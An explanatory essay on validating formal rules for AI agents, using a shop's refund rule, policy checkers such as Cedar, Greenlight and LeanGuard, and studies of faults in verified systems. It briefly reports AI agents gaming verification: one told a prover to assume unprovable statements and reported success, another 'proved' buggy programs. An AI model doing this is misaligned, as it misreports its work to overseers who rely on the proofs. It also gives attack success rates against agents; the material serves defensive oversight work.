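For the musician, the short pattern means "any .mp3 file in this folder and any .txt file in that one", which is exactly right. The overlap averaged 0.89 across 41 real policies, counting the best of three attempts for each.

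A high overlap can still hide a serious omission. The tool counts all possible names of up to 100 characters, and almost all of these are very long strings that nobody would use. The fixed part of a lyrics file's name is two characters longer than that of a song's, so with 95 possible characters in each position, there are about 9,000 times fewer possible names for lyrics than for songs. A summary that left out the lyrics would have an overlap above 0.999. Vatsa and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but a straightforward remedy is to have a solver look for a name on which the two patterns differ and show it to the user.

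The tool can also summarise how two policies differ. When Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the 41 policies, it changed what 5 of them allowed. For 4 of those, the tool's summary had an overlap of 1.0 with the exact answer.

These scores measure how closely a summary matches a policy, not whether it helps people understand the policy. A pattern of file names may suit someone who manages files for a living, but a shop owner would need something else.

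For the refund rule, it might be enough to show the owner one number, the most that the agent could pay one customer in refunds that no manager has approved. Under reading a, there is no limit, because the agent can make any number of $200 refunds. Readings b and c also set no limit. Under d, the limit is $200 until the first approval of anything, after which there is no limit. Only the fifth rule keeps the limit at $200. An owner who reads "no limit" has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, although researchers have not yet tested this kind of summary on shop owners.

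### Explanations written by a language model

Asking a language model what a rule means is easier than computing a summary. Vatsa and colleagues used 580 access policies to test how far such explanations can be trusted. As in Amrollahi and colleagues' round trips, a model explained each policy and then, in a new session, rebuilt it from the explanation. A solver compared the rebuilt policy with the original.

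The best model, Grok 3, succeeded for 93.7% of the policies. Models that did not reason step by step before answering succeeded for at most 45.8%. Reasoning models scored as low as 36%, and the paper singles out Claude 3.7 Sonnet for explaining policies well but rebuilding them badly. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from February 2025, so current models would probably do much better.

The researchers also had the reasoning models explain the rebuilt policies, then used software to compare the wording with that of the original explanations. The wording was 91% to 96% similar for all of these models, including those that had often changed the policy. Two rules can therefore have nearly identical explanations but allow different things.

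The models also had to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests. Half of the requests were allowed, so guessing would get about 50% right. The reasoning models got between 59% and 68% right. A solver answers such questions exactly, so it makes sense to let the solver decide what a rule allows and use the language model only to put the result into plain words.

### Checks that software can run alone

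Some mistakes are visible in the formula itself or in how it fits the model of the agent. Software should check for these first, so that the owner doesn't spend time judging a rule that can't work.

A rule can hold vacuously, meaning that it is true only because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose a programmer believes that the payment service records amounts in cents, and defines a large refund as one above 20,000 ($200). The service actually records dollars and rejects any refund above $5,000. The formula G(large → approved) is then true of every agent, because no refund is ever "large". The proof succeeds even for an agent that pays out $4,000 without approval.

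To detect this, a prover can try to prove G ¬large, meaning that a large refund never happens. If it succeeds, the agent satisfies the approval rule only because the rule never applies. More generally, a formula holds vacuously if it stays true no matter what replaces some part of it. In this example, the agent also satisfies a rule that large refunds happen only on Tuesdays. The software should show the owner an example of the rule applying, such as a $250 refund that has to wait for a manager, and report a problem if it can't produce one.

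**Rules can contradict each other.** A solver can look for a trace that satisfies all the rules together, and if none exists, no agent can obey them all. But this check can miss conflicts that arise only in some situations. The wishes of the patient and her daughter conflict, yet they pass the check because both hold if the patient never misses a dose. The solver finds the conflict only if it looks for a trace with a missed dose and no permission. So the solver should also check every situation that a rule mentions, and combinations of these situations.

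**A rule can be impossible for the agent to guarantee**, even though some trace satisfies it. For reading c, for example, a solver easily finds a trace in which a manager approves something, but no agent can force an approval. Logicians call a rule realisable if the agent has a way to satisfy it whatever everyone else does.

A policy can also block all access, as the musician's first one did. PolicySummarizer checks for this before it writes a summary. The block may be intentional, so software can only report it and prompt the user to confirm it.

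Siu and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves whether any plan could obey a rule. People don't need to do this when a solver can. But reading b passes all these checks. Large refunds can happen under it, it contradicts nothing, and an agent can easily obey it, so only the owner can reject it.

### What to do, in order

The following sequence puts the cheapest checks first and leaves reading until the end.

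| Step | For the refund rule | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the checks that need no human judgement | Show one large refund that has to wait for a manager | Software does this alone. Whether lay people can act on its warnings is untested |
| 2. Write down cases before seeing the rule | The owner lists five refunds to pay and five to refuse, and software compares them with the rule | Researchers have used known examples to score specifications, but not with lay people |
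| 3. Judge cases on which candidate rules disagree | "The agent gives one customer $150 on Monday and $150 on Tuesday. Is that all right?" | 15 programmers, who judged tests of code, and novices, who judged LTL traces |
| 4. Look at the worst an obedient agent could do | "After one approval, the agent pays $5,000 to a stranger." | Hurley and colleagues suggest it. No direct test |
| 5. Read a summary computed from the rule | The most the agent can pay one customer without approval | Researchers scored summaries of 41 access policies by computer, which doesn't show whether people understand them |
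| 6. Read the rule in English, and ask a second person to look for a fault | Compare it with the owner's original sentence | Members of the public read rules alone, with poor results. No test with a second reader |

If any step reveals a mistake, somebody has to correct the formula and start again from the first step, because a correction can break something that worked before. The owner doesn't have to answer the old questions again, because software can save the answers and check each new version against them, as TiCoder does with the tests its users approve. When a rule changes, a solver can also list what the new version allows that the old one didn't, and what it no longer allows, so the owner only has to judge the differences.

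People tend to approve what they are shown. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several rules and asking which one is right, instead of asking whether a single rule is right. It is also worth including a deliberate mistake, such as a refund limit that doesn't mention approvals, to see whether the owner is still checking.

Tests with lay people have mostly covered reading, the step that works worst. The evidence for the more promising steps comes largely from programmers, and nobody has tried the whole sequence with people like the shop owner.

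## Applying the rules to an AI agent

After the shop owner has approved a rule, a language model still chooses the agent's next action, and no proof covers that choice. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises companies to treat the model as untrusted because it can make things up or follow instructions hidden in a message. But the model can affect the world only through its tools, so today's products put a checker between the agent and the tools.

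These products usually verify two things. Before the agent starts, a solver analyses the rules, for example to find contradictions. While the agent runs, the checker tests each proposed tool call against the rules. This test is a simple calculation that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Neither step covers the model's reasoning or what happens in the world after a call, so a goal such as "give customers good advice" still needs other kinds of assurance.

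### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a $450 coffee machine, order 5127, arrived broken. The owner's rule is that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval for that order and that amount.

1. **The agent proposes a call.** The model writes a structured request to refund $450 on order 5127. No money has moved yet.
2. **The checker gathers facts.** It reads the order number and the amount from the request, the customer's identity from the login system, and the approval from the shop's approvals log.
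3. **The checker evaluates the rule.** The refund is above $200, so the answer depends on whether a manager has approved it.
4. **The call passes or the checker blocks it.** If the approval is there, the request goes to the payment service. Otherwise the agent gets a refusal and can ask a manager.

Some of the facts in the second step are more trustworthy than others. AWS's post points out that a customer's membership tier can come from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while the quantity in an order comes from the model's request. Relying on the request is harmless for the refund amount, because the payment service will pay whatever amount the request specifies. But a field such as "reason: arrived broken" is only the model's account of what happened. If the owner wants a higher limit for broken goods, the rule should depend on a better source, such as a staff member's inspection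 record.

### A correct rule with a wrong fact

Suppose a manager has already refused this request because the customer has received a replacement. The approvals log has an entry with the order number, the amount, the manager's name and the word "refused". The programmer who wrote the lookup had seen only approved refunds in the log, so the lookup searches for the right order and amount but doesn't check whether the refund was approved.

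| | What the checker receives | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is above $200 | Yes | Yes |
| A manager approved it | Yes | No |
| What the rule requires | Pay | Block |

The rule matches what the owner meant, and the checker applies it correctly, but the shop still pays $450 that its manager had refused to pay. The failed assumption, which belongs in W, is that the lookup reports an approval only when a manager has given one.

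People can find this kind of mistake without knowing formal logic. The programmer can test the lookup on refused, withdrawn and half-finished entries. Each week, the owner can also show a manager ten refunds that passed as "approved" and ask whether the manager really approved them.

### Cedar: rules about one call

AWS first offered such a checker, called Policy, in December 2025 as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), Policy intercepts every tool call, and teams can write rules in plain language that software then converts to Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions.

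A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. The checker allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. AWS gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds only below $500.

A language model drafts the rules from plain language. Software then checks that they refer to tools and fields that exist. Finally, a solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing, or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, the author meant to permit refunds to customers whose tier is gold or platinum, but the rule required the tier to be both, which is impossible.

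The solver also examines the rules together. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because a prohibition overrides a permission, gold customers get no refunds. The solver can report this, but it can't determine which rule is wrong. Somebody may have typed "below" instead of "above" in the second.

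The solver can also compare two versions of a rule. For example, a shop gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited editions. Somebody changes the exception to "unless they include limited editions and the order is for more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the change looks like a restriction. The solver labels the new version "more permissive", which is a useful warning for people who approve rules by reading them.

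### Dogwood: rules about what happened earlier

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so its rules can't depend on what the agent did before. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if somebody approved the sale of the same number of shares of the same stock within the previous hour.

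Because the rule specifies the stock and the number of shares, one approval does not permit every later sale, whereas under reading b of the refund rule one approval permitted every later refund. Whoever writes the rule still has to decide whether an approval should cover a second, identical sale in the same hour. Checking for a past approval also avoids a common misunderstanding about "until". When the agent proposes a sale, the approval is either in the record or not, so nobody has to choose between the weak and strong versions of the word.

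These conditions can only cover the previous 24 hours, so a shop whose managers may take a weekend to reply would do better to keep its own log of approvals and check it when the refund is due.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the tools for analysing Cedar rules do not work on conditions about earlier events. The checker can still enforce a rule with such a condition on every call, but those tools cannot show in advance what the rule allows. Such rules also require a trustworthy record of events, with reliable times and consistent names.

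Dogwood cannot yet require that something eventually happens, although InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add this. A checker that only passes or blocks calls can enforce Jackson's prohibitions but not his commands. If the only manager is ill, the checker can stop the agent from paying without approval, but it can't make the agent ask the deputy. The shop needs something else to do that, such as a timer that alerts a person when a request has waited a day.

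### Greenlight: rules drafted from company documents

In December 2026 AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which does more of the drafting. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the sequence:

1. A team chooses which tools and network connections the agent may use, and gives a language model material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
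2. The model drafts rules.
3. A solver flags rules that conflict, and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a checker outside the agent, which enforces them on each call.

The fourth step suits non-experts because it shows them cases instead of formulas. A shop owner who sees that a new rule would have blocked last Tuesday's $90 refund can say whether it should have been blocked.

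AWS's publicity overstates what a solver can do. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that AWS describes automated reasoning as a way to prove or disprove statements with "100% certainty". This is fair for statements about rules and a model of the tools, but a solver can't show whether the rules are the ones the company wanted.

Frank Dickson, an industry analyst quoted in the Chinese trade report *AWS推出Greenlight* (CBINEWS, 2026), considers Greenlight a real advance because its solver searches the possible orders of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. But the analysis assumes that the tools correctly report what they did, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof won't catch the error. Dickson also says that some questions get no definite answer.

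Companies have so far mostly announced plans. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of lenders' policies, and that Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. Neither plan is evidence that Greenlight works in practice.

### What a proof about permissions adds

A run-time check covers only the current call, while a proof about permissions can show in advance what the rules as a whole let an agent do. Suppose the shop's agent may read customers' records and send email to any address. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they would let the agent email one customer's record to another. Frank Dickson describes combinations like this as a typical way that data leaks, and says Greenlight looks for them.

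The chip maker NVIDIA offers a similar tool in OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments). NVIDIA describes a supervisor that checks each outgoing request and can, for example, let an agent read data through a service but not change it. A separate Policy Prover verifies which permissions a policy grants. The owner could use it to learn about the email problem before the agent handles its first complaint, and then limit email to the address on the customer's own order.

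Such a proof still requires someone to state which combinations are unacceptable. A marketing firm, for example, may want its agent to both read customer records and send email, because that is the agent's job.

### A checker with its own proof

The products above ask customers to trust the program that evaluates the rules. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a research system that proves this program correct in the proof language Lean. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these are true:

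- At least one permission covers the call.
- Every requirement that applies to it holds.
- No prohibition applies to it.
- Every fact the rules need is available and in the right form.

The last condition matters when information is missing. Suppose a rule blocks refunds on orders with an open chargeback, and the bank's system is down. LeanGuard treats the lack of an answer as an error and blocks the refund, while a carelessly written program might treat it as "no chargeback" and pay.

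The researchers proved that, for every history of events, the program gives exactly the answer that the rules' definition in temporal logic requires. Lean checks these proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so individual calls don't need new ones. If the facts are accurate and every call that matters goes through the checker, the agent cannot do anything the formal policy forbids.

People and a language model write the policy. For one set of tests, software drafted rules from the written policies of a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and reviewers corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Sankar and colleagues say that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made in this step.

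They then tried five versions of the language model Qwen on simulated customer-service conversations. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they made none. The theorem predicts this, so the result is little evidence of whether the formal rules matched the written policies.

Comparing the conversations with the written policies is more informative, though less exact. A language model acting as judge flagged violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when agents had LeanGuard and received an explanation of each refusal. The researchers examined the 88 conversations flagged with LeanGuard. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, but others revealed requirements missing from the formal policy or incorrect records of a customer's consent.

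The consent errors are a real example of the $450 problem. In these tests, a separate language model stood in for a trusted screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. LeanGuard sensibly ties each confirmation to one action and lets the agent use it only once, but it can't detect that the customer never agreed. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

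### Default-deny and the cost of strict rules

AgentCore, Greenlight and LeanGuard all block anything that no rule permits, a policy engineers call default-deny. This partly solves the problem of missing rules. If the owner never thought about discounts, an agent with access to a discount tool can't use it until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

But default-deny blocks only actions that no permission covers. Suppose the owner permits refunds up to $200 and forgets to require that they go to the original card. The permission then covers refunds to other cards too, so default-deny won't block them unless the owner thinks to add that condition.

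Default-deny can also block actions by accident. AWS warns that if a rule depends on an earlier action, the owner must permit that action too. An owner who permits share sales after an approval, but forgets to permit the approval tool, blocks every sale.

Strict checking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation. When refusals also identified the failed rule and included a hint, agents completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the result without the checker could be due to chance. Explaining refusals to the agent is therefore worthwhile.

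A second set of tests used a much stricter policy, which let agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. Direct attacks, in which somebody instructs the agent to do harm, succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%. But the agents' success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tests, they could not register a patient.

On the telecom tasks, which rarely required any changes, the agents still succeeded about 75% of the time, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. How much a strict rule limits an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the work. For the shop, a read-only agent would be very safe but almost useless, since customers who complain usually want something done.

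An owner can look for such problems before customers run into them. AgentCore has a log-only mode, in which the checker records whether it would have allowed each call but blocks nothing. A new rule gives no protection in this mode, so a person should keep approving the risky calls until the owner starts enforcing the rule.

### Who writes and approves the rules

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) names security, compliance and operations teams, who work outside software development, as the people who define the rules. Many of them are non-experts in the sense used here, but consultants may help them. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting firms that customers "need your help" to put tools like these into use.

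It is hard to say how well these people will do. AWS claims in its post on Cedar that the solver's feedback significantly improves the accuracy of the rules, but gives no figures. It also claims that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar rule about discounts, but reports no test of this. Siu and colleagues' participants did poorly with temporal logic, but Cedar's rules are simpler, so people may well do better with them. Pogorelec's report on Greenlight mentions no measurement of how often teams approve the right rule, and LeanGuard's experiments tested agents, not the people who reviewed its policy.

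This would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could give compliance officers a written policy and ten drafted rules, three of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong rules the officers approve when they have a list of blocked calls and when they don't.

Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that several departments, such as security, legal and finance, may have to agree on a rule before anyone can write it.

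### When past behaviour becomes policy

Rules need to change as a business changes. Pogorelec reports that after a Greenlight customer starts using an agent, the customer's team can provide records of the agent's recent activity, and Greenlight proposes new rules for the team to approve. NVIDIA describes a related arrangement in which an agent that encounters a restriction can propose a change to the policy, and a person makes the final decision.

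Logs are a good source of cases that nobody foresaw, but they record what people did, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose the agent asks managers to approve 40 refunds between $200 and $300 over three months, and they approve 39. A system that learns from the log might propose raising the limit to $300. That could be right, but the managers may have been busy and approved nearly everything, or the agent may have asked only about good cases because a manager would review them. If the owner accepts the proposal, the agent will be allowed to make these refunds without asking, and the solver will not flag the new limit as a mistake.

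A list of blocked calls would not reveal the problem. Raising a limit blocks nothing new, so the list would be empty, and the owner might take that as a good sign. The owner needs a list of requests that the new rule allows and the old one didn't. Cedar's comparison tool can at least report that a rule has become more permissive.

| What the owner looks at | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
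|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls that the new rule would block | A rule that is too strict | A rule that is too loose |
| Requests that only the new rule allows | A rule that has become looser | Mistakes that were already in the old rule |
| Decisions in log-only mode | Trouble with everyday cases | Rare events, such as a chargeback |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that works out how to change a policy so that it passes the customer's own tests. If one of those tests is wrong, the feature will introduce the same mistake into the policy.

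Approving a rule also matters more than approving a single action. An owner who carelessly approves a higher refund limit accepts every refund the new limit allows, whereas a manager's careless approval of one refund loses at most that refund. AWS's post warns that people get tired of approving every action, which is one reason to let rules decide instead. But it is reasonable to spend much longer on a change to the rules than on any single request, and to ask the managers why they approved those 39 refunds before changing anything.

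Frank Dickson recommends giving each rule a named owner, as companies do for the rules that protect their networks. Until the rules have proved trustworthy, he also recommends keeping a person involved in any irreversible action. The shop could also record each rule's purpose and the date it was last changed. If the $200 limit exists because of fraud, whoever reviews the proposal for $300 should look at fraud figures, which a log of approved refunds doesn't contain.

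## Working out how much assurance is left

Suppose the shop's agent now has 20 formal rules. A solver has found no contradictions among them, and a formally verified checker applies them to every tool call. The owner's insurer asks how likely the agent is to do only what the owner wants. The answer depends mostly on faults that the checker's proof doesn't rule out.

### Four faults

| Fault | Example from the shop | What a proof does about it | How people can find it |
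|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody wrote down that refunds go back to the original card | Nothing | Interviews, obstacle analysis, complaints |
| Unfaithful rule | One approval unlocks every later refund | Nothing, because the proof is about the wrong rule | The owner judges revealing cases |
| Wrong model or input | The lookup counts a refusal as an approval | Takes the input for granted, unless somebody also verifies the lookup | Tests and spot checks |
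| Faulty checker | A program accepts a proof or a tool call that it should reject | A second proof can cover the program that applies the rules, but not the tool that checks the second proof | Other checkers, and false proofs submitted as a test |

A proof excludes behaviour in the model that breaks a written rule, but it does not fully exclude any of these. Excluding rule-breaking behaviour is still valuable because such errors are common in ordinary software and hard to find by testing.

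### Where verified systems failed

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests. They found 16.

| Where the bug was | Number | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and memory | 11 | Wrong model or input |
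| Verification tools | 3 | Faulty checker |
| Specifications | 2 | One missing rule, one unfaithful rule |
| The verified protocols, which govern how the computers cooperate | 0 | The kind a proof excludes |

One of the 11 bugs lost data because a server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one. The proof had assumed that saving to disk always works. In one of the tool bugs, a build program failed to detect the message that the prover had crashed, and reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

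In the case of the missing rule, the specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although the real program had code to ensure this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the requests were refunds, a shop could then pay the same refund twice because the network delivered the request twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't count it as a bug. Only the people who commission a system can settle such a disagreement.

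The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is the best evidence in favour of verification. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, but they are much larger, so the comparison is rough. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because a verified component fails only if somebody makes a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. They studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on code and specifications, so their counts don't show how common each fault is elsewhere.

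*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a more recent example with a similar pattern. An AI agent ran a verified compression library on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash the library's unverified archive reader.

### Errors in the specifications themselves

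Later studies that looked more closely at specifications found worse results. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming problems with formal specifications written by people. They judged 80 of the specifications to be faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the writer had misused the formal language. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". In the refund rule, this mistake would require a large, approved refund at every step. Another 13 problems had sound specifications, but their English descriptions also allowed a different, defensible reading.

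Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. So a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right.

The redundancy that protected the older systems also weakens when one AI agent writes the program, the specification and the proof. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) gave an agent and a verifier 103 correct programs and 103 with known bugs. The agent "proved" 98% of each group. A buggy program can't meet its specification, so the agent must have proved something about a different program, property or set of assumptions. Lahiri then split the work into stages and kept the goal of the proof out of the translation. With Dafny as the verifier, this method gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right.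 Most of the errors came from wrong assumptions about a program's inputs.

Tests can catch such faults if they don't share the author's assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and a prover checked, with 49,280 statements proved. In one module, an agent had swapped two fields in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake appeared when the module tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independently written program. A shop can similarly test its agent on complaints that staff have already settled.

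### When the checker is wrong

Faults in proof checkers are rarer, but people and AI systems have started to look for them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the disproof passed both Lean's own checker and Nanoda, a separately written one. According to Lean's release note (2026), the two programs had different bugs, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Using two checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against somebody who searches for a false proof that both will accept.

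A proof's list of assumptions sometimes reveals the problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code, and the list included the extra assumption that the compiler was correct. Kumar's false proof had no such entry, so the absence of extra assumptions isn't enough to trust a proof.

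Both false proofs were deliberate demonstrations, and a bad lookup is a greater risk to a small shop. But an agent under pressure to deliver a proof may also cheat. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the statements it couldn't prove and then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed.

### A simple calculation

The insurer would probably like a number. Here is a simple way to get one for unfaithful rules. Suppose each of n rules is faithful with probability p when somebody first formalises it, and a review catches a share d of the unfaithful ones, which somebody then corrects. A rule stays unfaithful only if the formalisation goes wrong and the review misses it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). If the rules are independent, the chance that all of them end up faithful is

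(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

I will take n = 20 and p = 0.95. Nobody has measured p for lay people's own rules, so 0.95 is an assumption.

The values of d come from a single task in a user study of PolicySummarizer, the tool that summarises cloud permissions. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to list everything that an overly broad policy allowed. Only 25 of them (61%) did so correctly from the raw policy, but all 41 did with the tool's summary. The true value of d could still be below 100%. By the rule of three, if nobody fails in n attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 41 attempts that is 7.3%, so the lower bound for d is 0.927.

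The table also shows what happens if p is different.

| p | No review | d = 0.61 | d = 0.927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| **0.95** | **36%** | **67%** | **93%** |
| 0.80 | 1% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.58 | Almost 0% | 3% | 54% |

With p = 0.95, one rule in 20 is wrong on average before any review, and the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A good review raises that chance to 93%. But 0.95 may be too high. The last row uses the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' online participants, who filled in smart-home templates for tasks that were often tricky. About half of CLEVER's specifications were sound, even though people who knew the formal language wrote them. However, Saha and colleagues' system got over 96% of short, clear sentences right.

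The value of d is even less certain. Vatsa and colleagues' participants had software backgrounds, and they saw the raw policy before the summary, so some may have learned from the first attempt. More importantly, 41 people looked at a single fault, so the result measures how many people can catch that fault, whereas d is the share of all faults that one person would catch.

The formula also doesn't account for rules the owner forgot to include. If there is a 30% chance that the owner forgot an important one, independent of the other errors, 93% falls to 65%. I made up the 30%, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

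### Shared errors

The formula treats errors as independent, and they often aren't. Suppose all 20 rules use the word "approved", and the only possible error is in its definition, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Then the chance that every rule is faithful without any review is 95%, rather than the 36% the formula gives. But if the definition is wrong, all 20 rules are unfaithful, so the average number of unfaithful rules is one in both cases.

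Errors that the writer and the reviewer share are worse, because they lower d. An owner who misses an ambiguity while writing a rule may well miss it again while reviewing it. If the reviewer can't see a fifth of the faults and catches 92.7% of the rest, the overall d is 0.74 and the 93% falls to 77%.

For the same reason, it's hard to say how much a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers each catch 61% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 85%, and the chance that all 20 rules are faithful rises from 67% to 86%. If they miss the same faults, that chance stays at 67%.

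*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, gives some idea of how much reviewers' findings overlap. Of its two AI auditors, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 specification defects and Codex found 30. They had 25 in common, so together they found 38. If they worked independently, the standard estimate of the total is 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which leaves roughly two that neither found. If they tend to overlook the same kind of defect, there could be many more, and the overlap wouldn't show it.

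It therefore makes sense to choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes, such as the owner, someone who handles complaints, and a language model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the formulas.

### Unequal stakes

The chance that every rule is faithful gives every rule equal weight. Suppose an error in the refund rule would cost the shop $20,000, while an error in any of the other 19 would cost $50. Each rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the owner has time to review either the refund rule or the other 19. The review catches 92.7% of errors.

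| What the owner reviews | Chance that all 20 are faithful | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | $1,048 |
| The 19 minor rules | 89% | $1,003 |
| The refund rule | 38% | $121 |

Reviewing the refund rule is the better use of the owner's time because it greatly reduces the expected loss. Reviewing the minor rules would bring the percentage reviewed much higher but hardly reduce that loss. An owner should therefore estimate how much an error in each rule could cost before anyone noticed, and first review the rules where that cost is highest.

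### What an assurance statement should contain

A customer can't tell from the phrase "formally verified" which of these faults remain. This can cause trouble, as it did in a dispute about two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities that verification had not caught, nine of them in unverified code, and argues that users weren't clearly told what the proofs covered. One bug caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The company Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of libcrux is verified yet, and that its code repository documents what is proved for each module. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), then reported three bugs in the verified part, two of them in the mathematical specification. Both companies have a stake in the dispute, but both could be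 right about the documentation, since a customer who sees only the word "verified" isn't helped by a careful note in a repository.

Philipp's paper has a better model, a section on what must be true for the proofs to mean what they seem to mean. It covers whether the specification matches the published standard, which parts the prover never examined, the compiler, and the tests, among other things. For the shop, a statement could look like this (the results are invented):

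| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rules in plain language | "No refund may take a customer's total for 30 days above $200 unless a manager has approved that refund, for that order and that amount." The other 19 follow. |
| What the proof covers | Given correct facts, the checker passes no tool call that breaks the formal rules. The versions of the tools and the proof's list of assumptions are attached. |
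| Who validated the rules, and how | The owner and the complaints clerk, separately, on 3 March. They judged cases before they saw the rules. We also planted eight wrong rules. The owner caught seven and the clerk six, and both missed the same one. |
| Assumptions | The approvals log is accurate, the lookup reads it correctly, and no refund bypasses the checker. A manager checks ten refunds a week. |
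| Goals not covered | Good advice, promises the agent makes in its messages, and refunds through the customer's bank |
| When to review it | When the agent gets a new tool, when the log's format changes, after any loss above $500, and otherwise every six months |

Suppliers are most likely to leave out the entry about validation, which matters most when the rules came from a non-expert. "The customer approved the rules" could mean that the owner clicked a button. The fault that both people missed is also worth recording, because it shows what sort of error may remain in the real rules.

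I would put these counts in the statement and leave out an overall percentage. A figure such as 93% depends on a guess about p, and readers will forget that. Any percentage included needs an explanation of what it is a percentage of, as An and colleagues' 99% soundness did. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) gives another example, in which AI agents tried to verify a cryptographic library written in C. The figure of 11 out of 25 for one attempt counted functions and didn't measure how much of the proof work was done. All the proof files passed a fresh check, but they didn't support a conclusion about the real library because nobody had justified the assumptions about the code around it.

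### Measuring p and d

Researchers could measure both numbers for lay people with methods that already exist. An experiment could work like this:

1. Recruit a few hundred people who know their work but not logic, such as shop managers, carers and compliance officers. Each states about five rules for an agent that they might really use.
2. Before anybody formalises the rules, each person judges about 30 cases. They judge some of them again two weeks later, which shows how stable their wishes are.
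3. A language model formalises the rules. A solver then looks for cases in which each formula differs from slightly altered versions of itself, and the person judges those too.
4. Where a formula and a person disagree, an interviewer who doesn't know which formula is under test finds out whether the person made a slip. The share of formulas that survive is an estimate of p.
5. Plant faults in the faithful formulas, for example by letting one approval cover every refund or by changing dollars to cents. Mix them with the unfaithful formulas from the previous step and with faithful ones.
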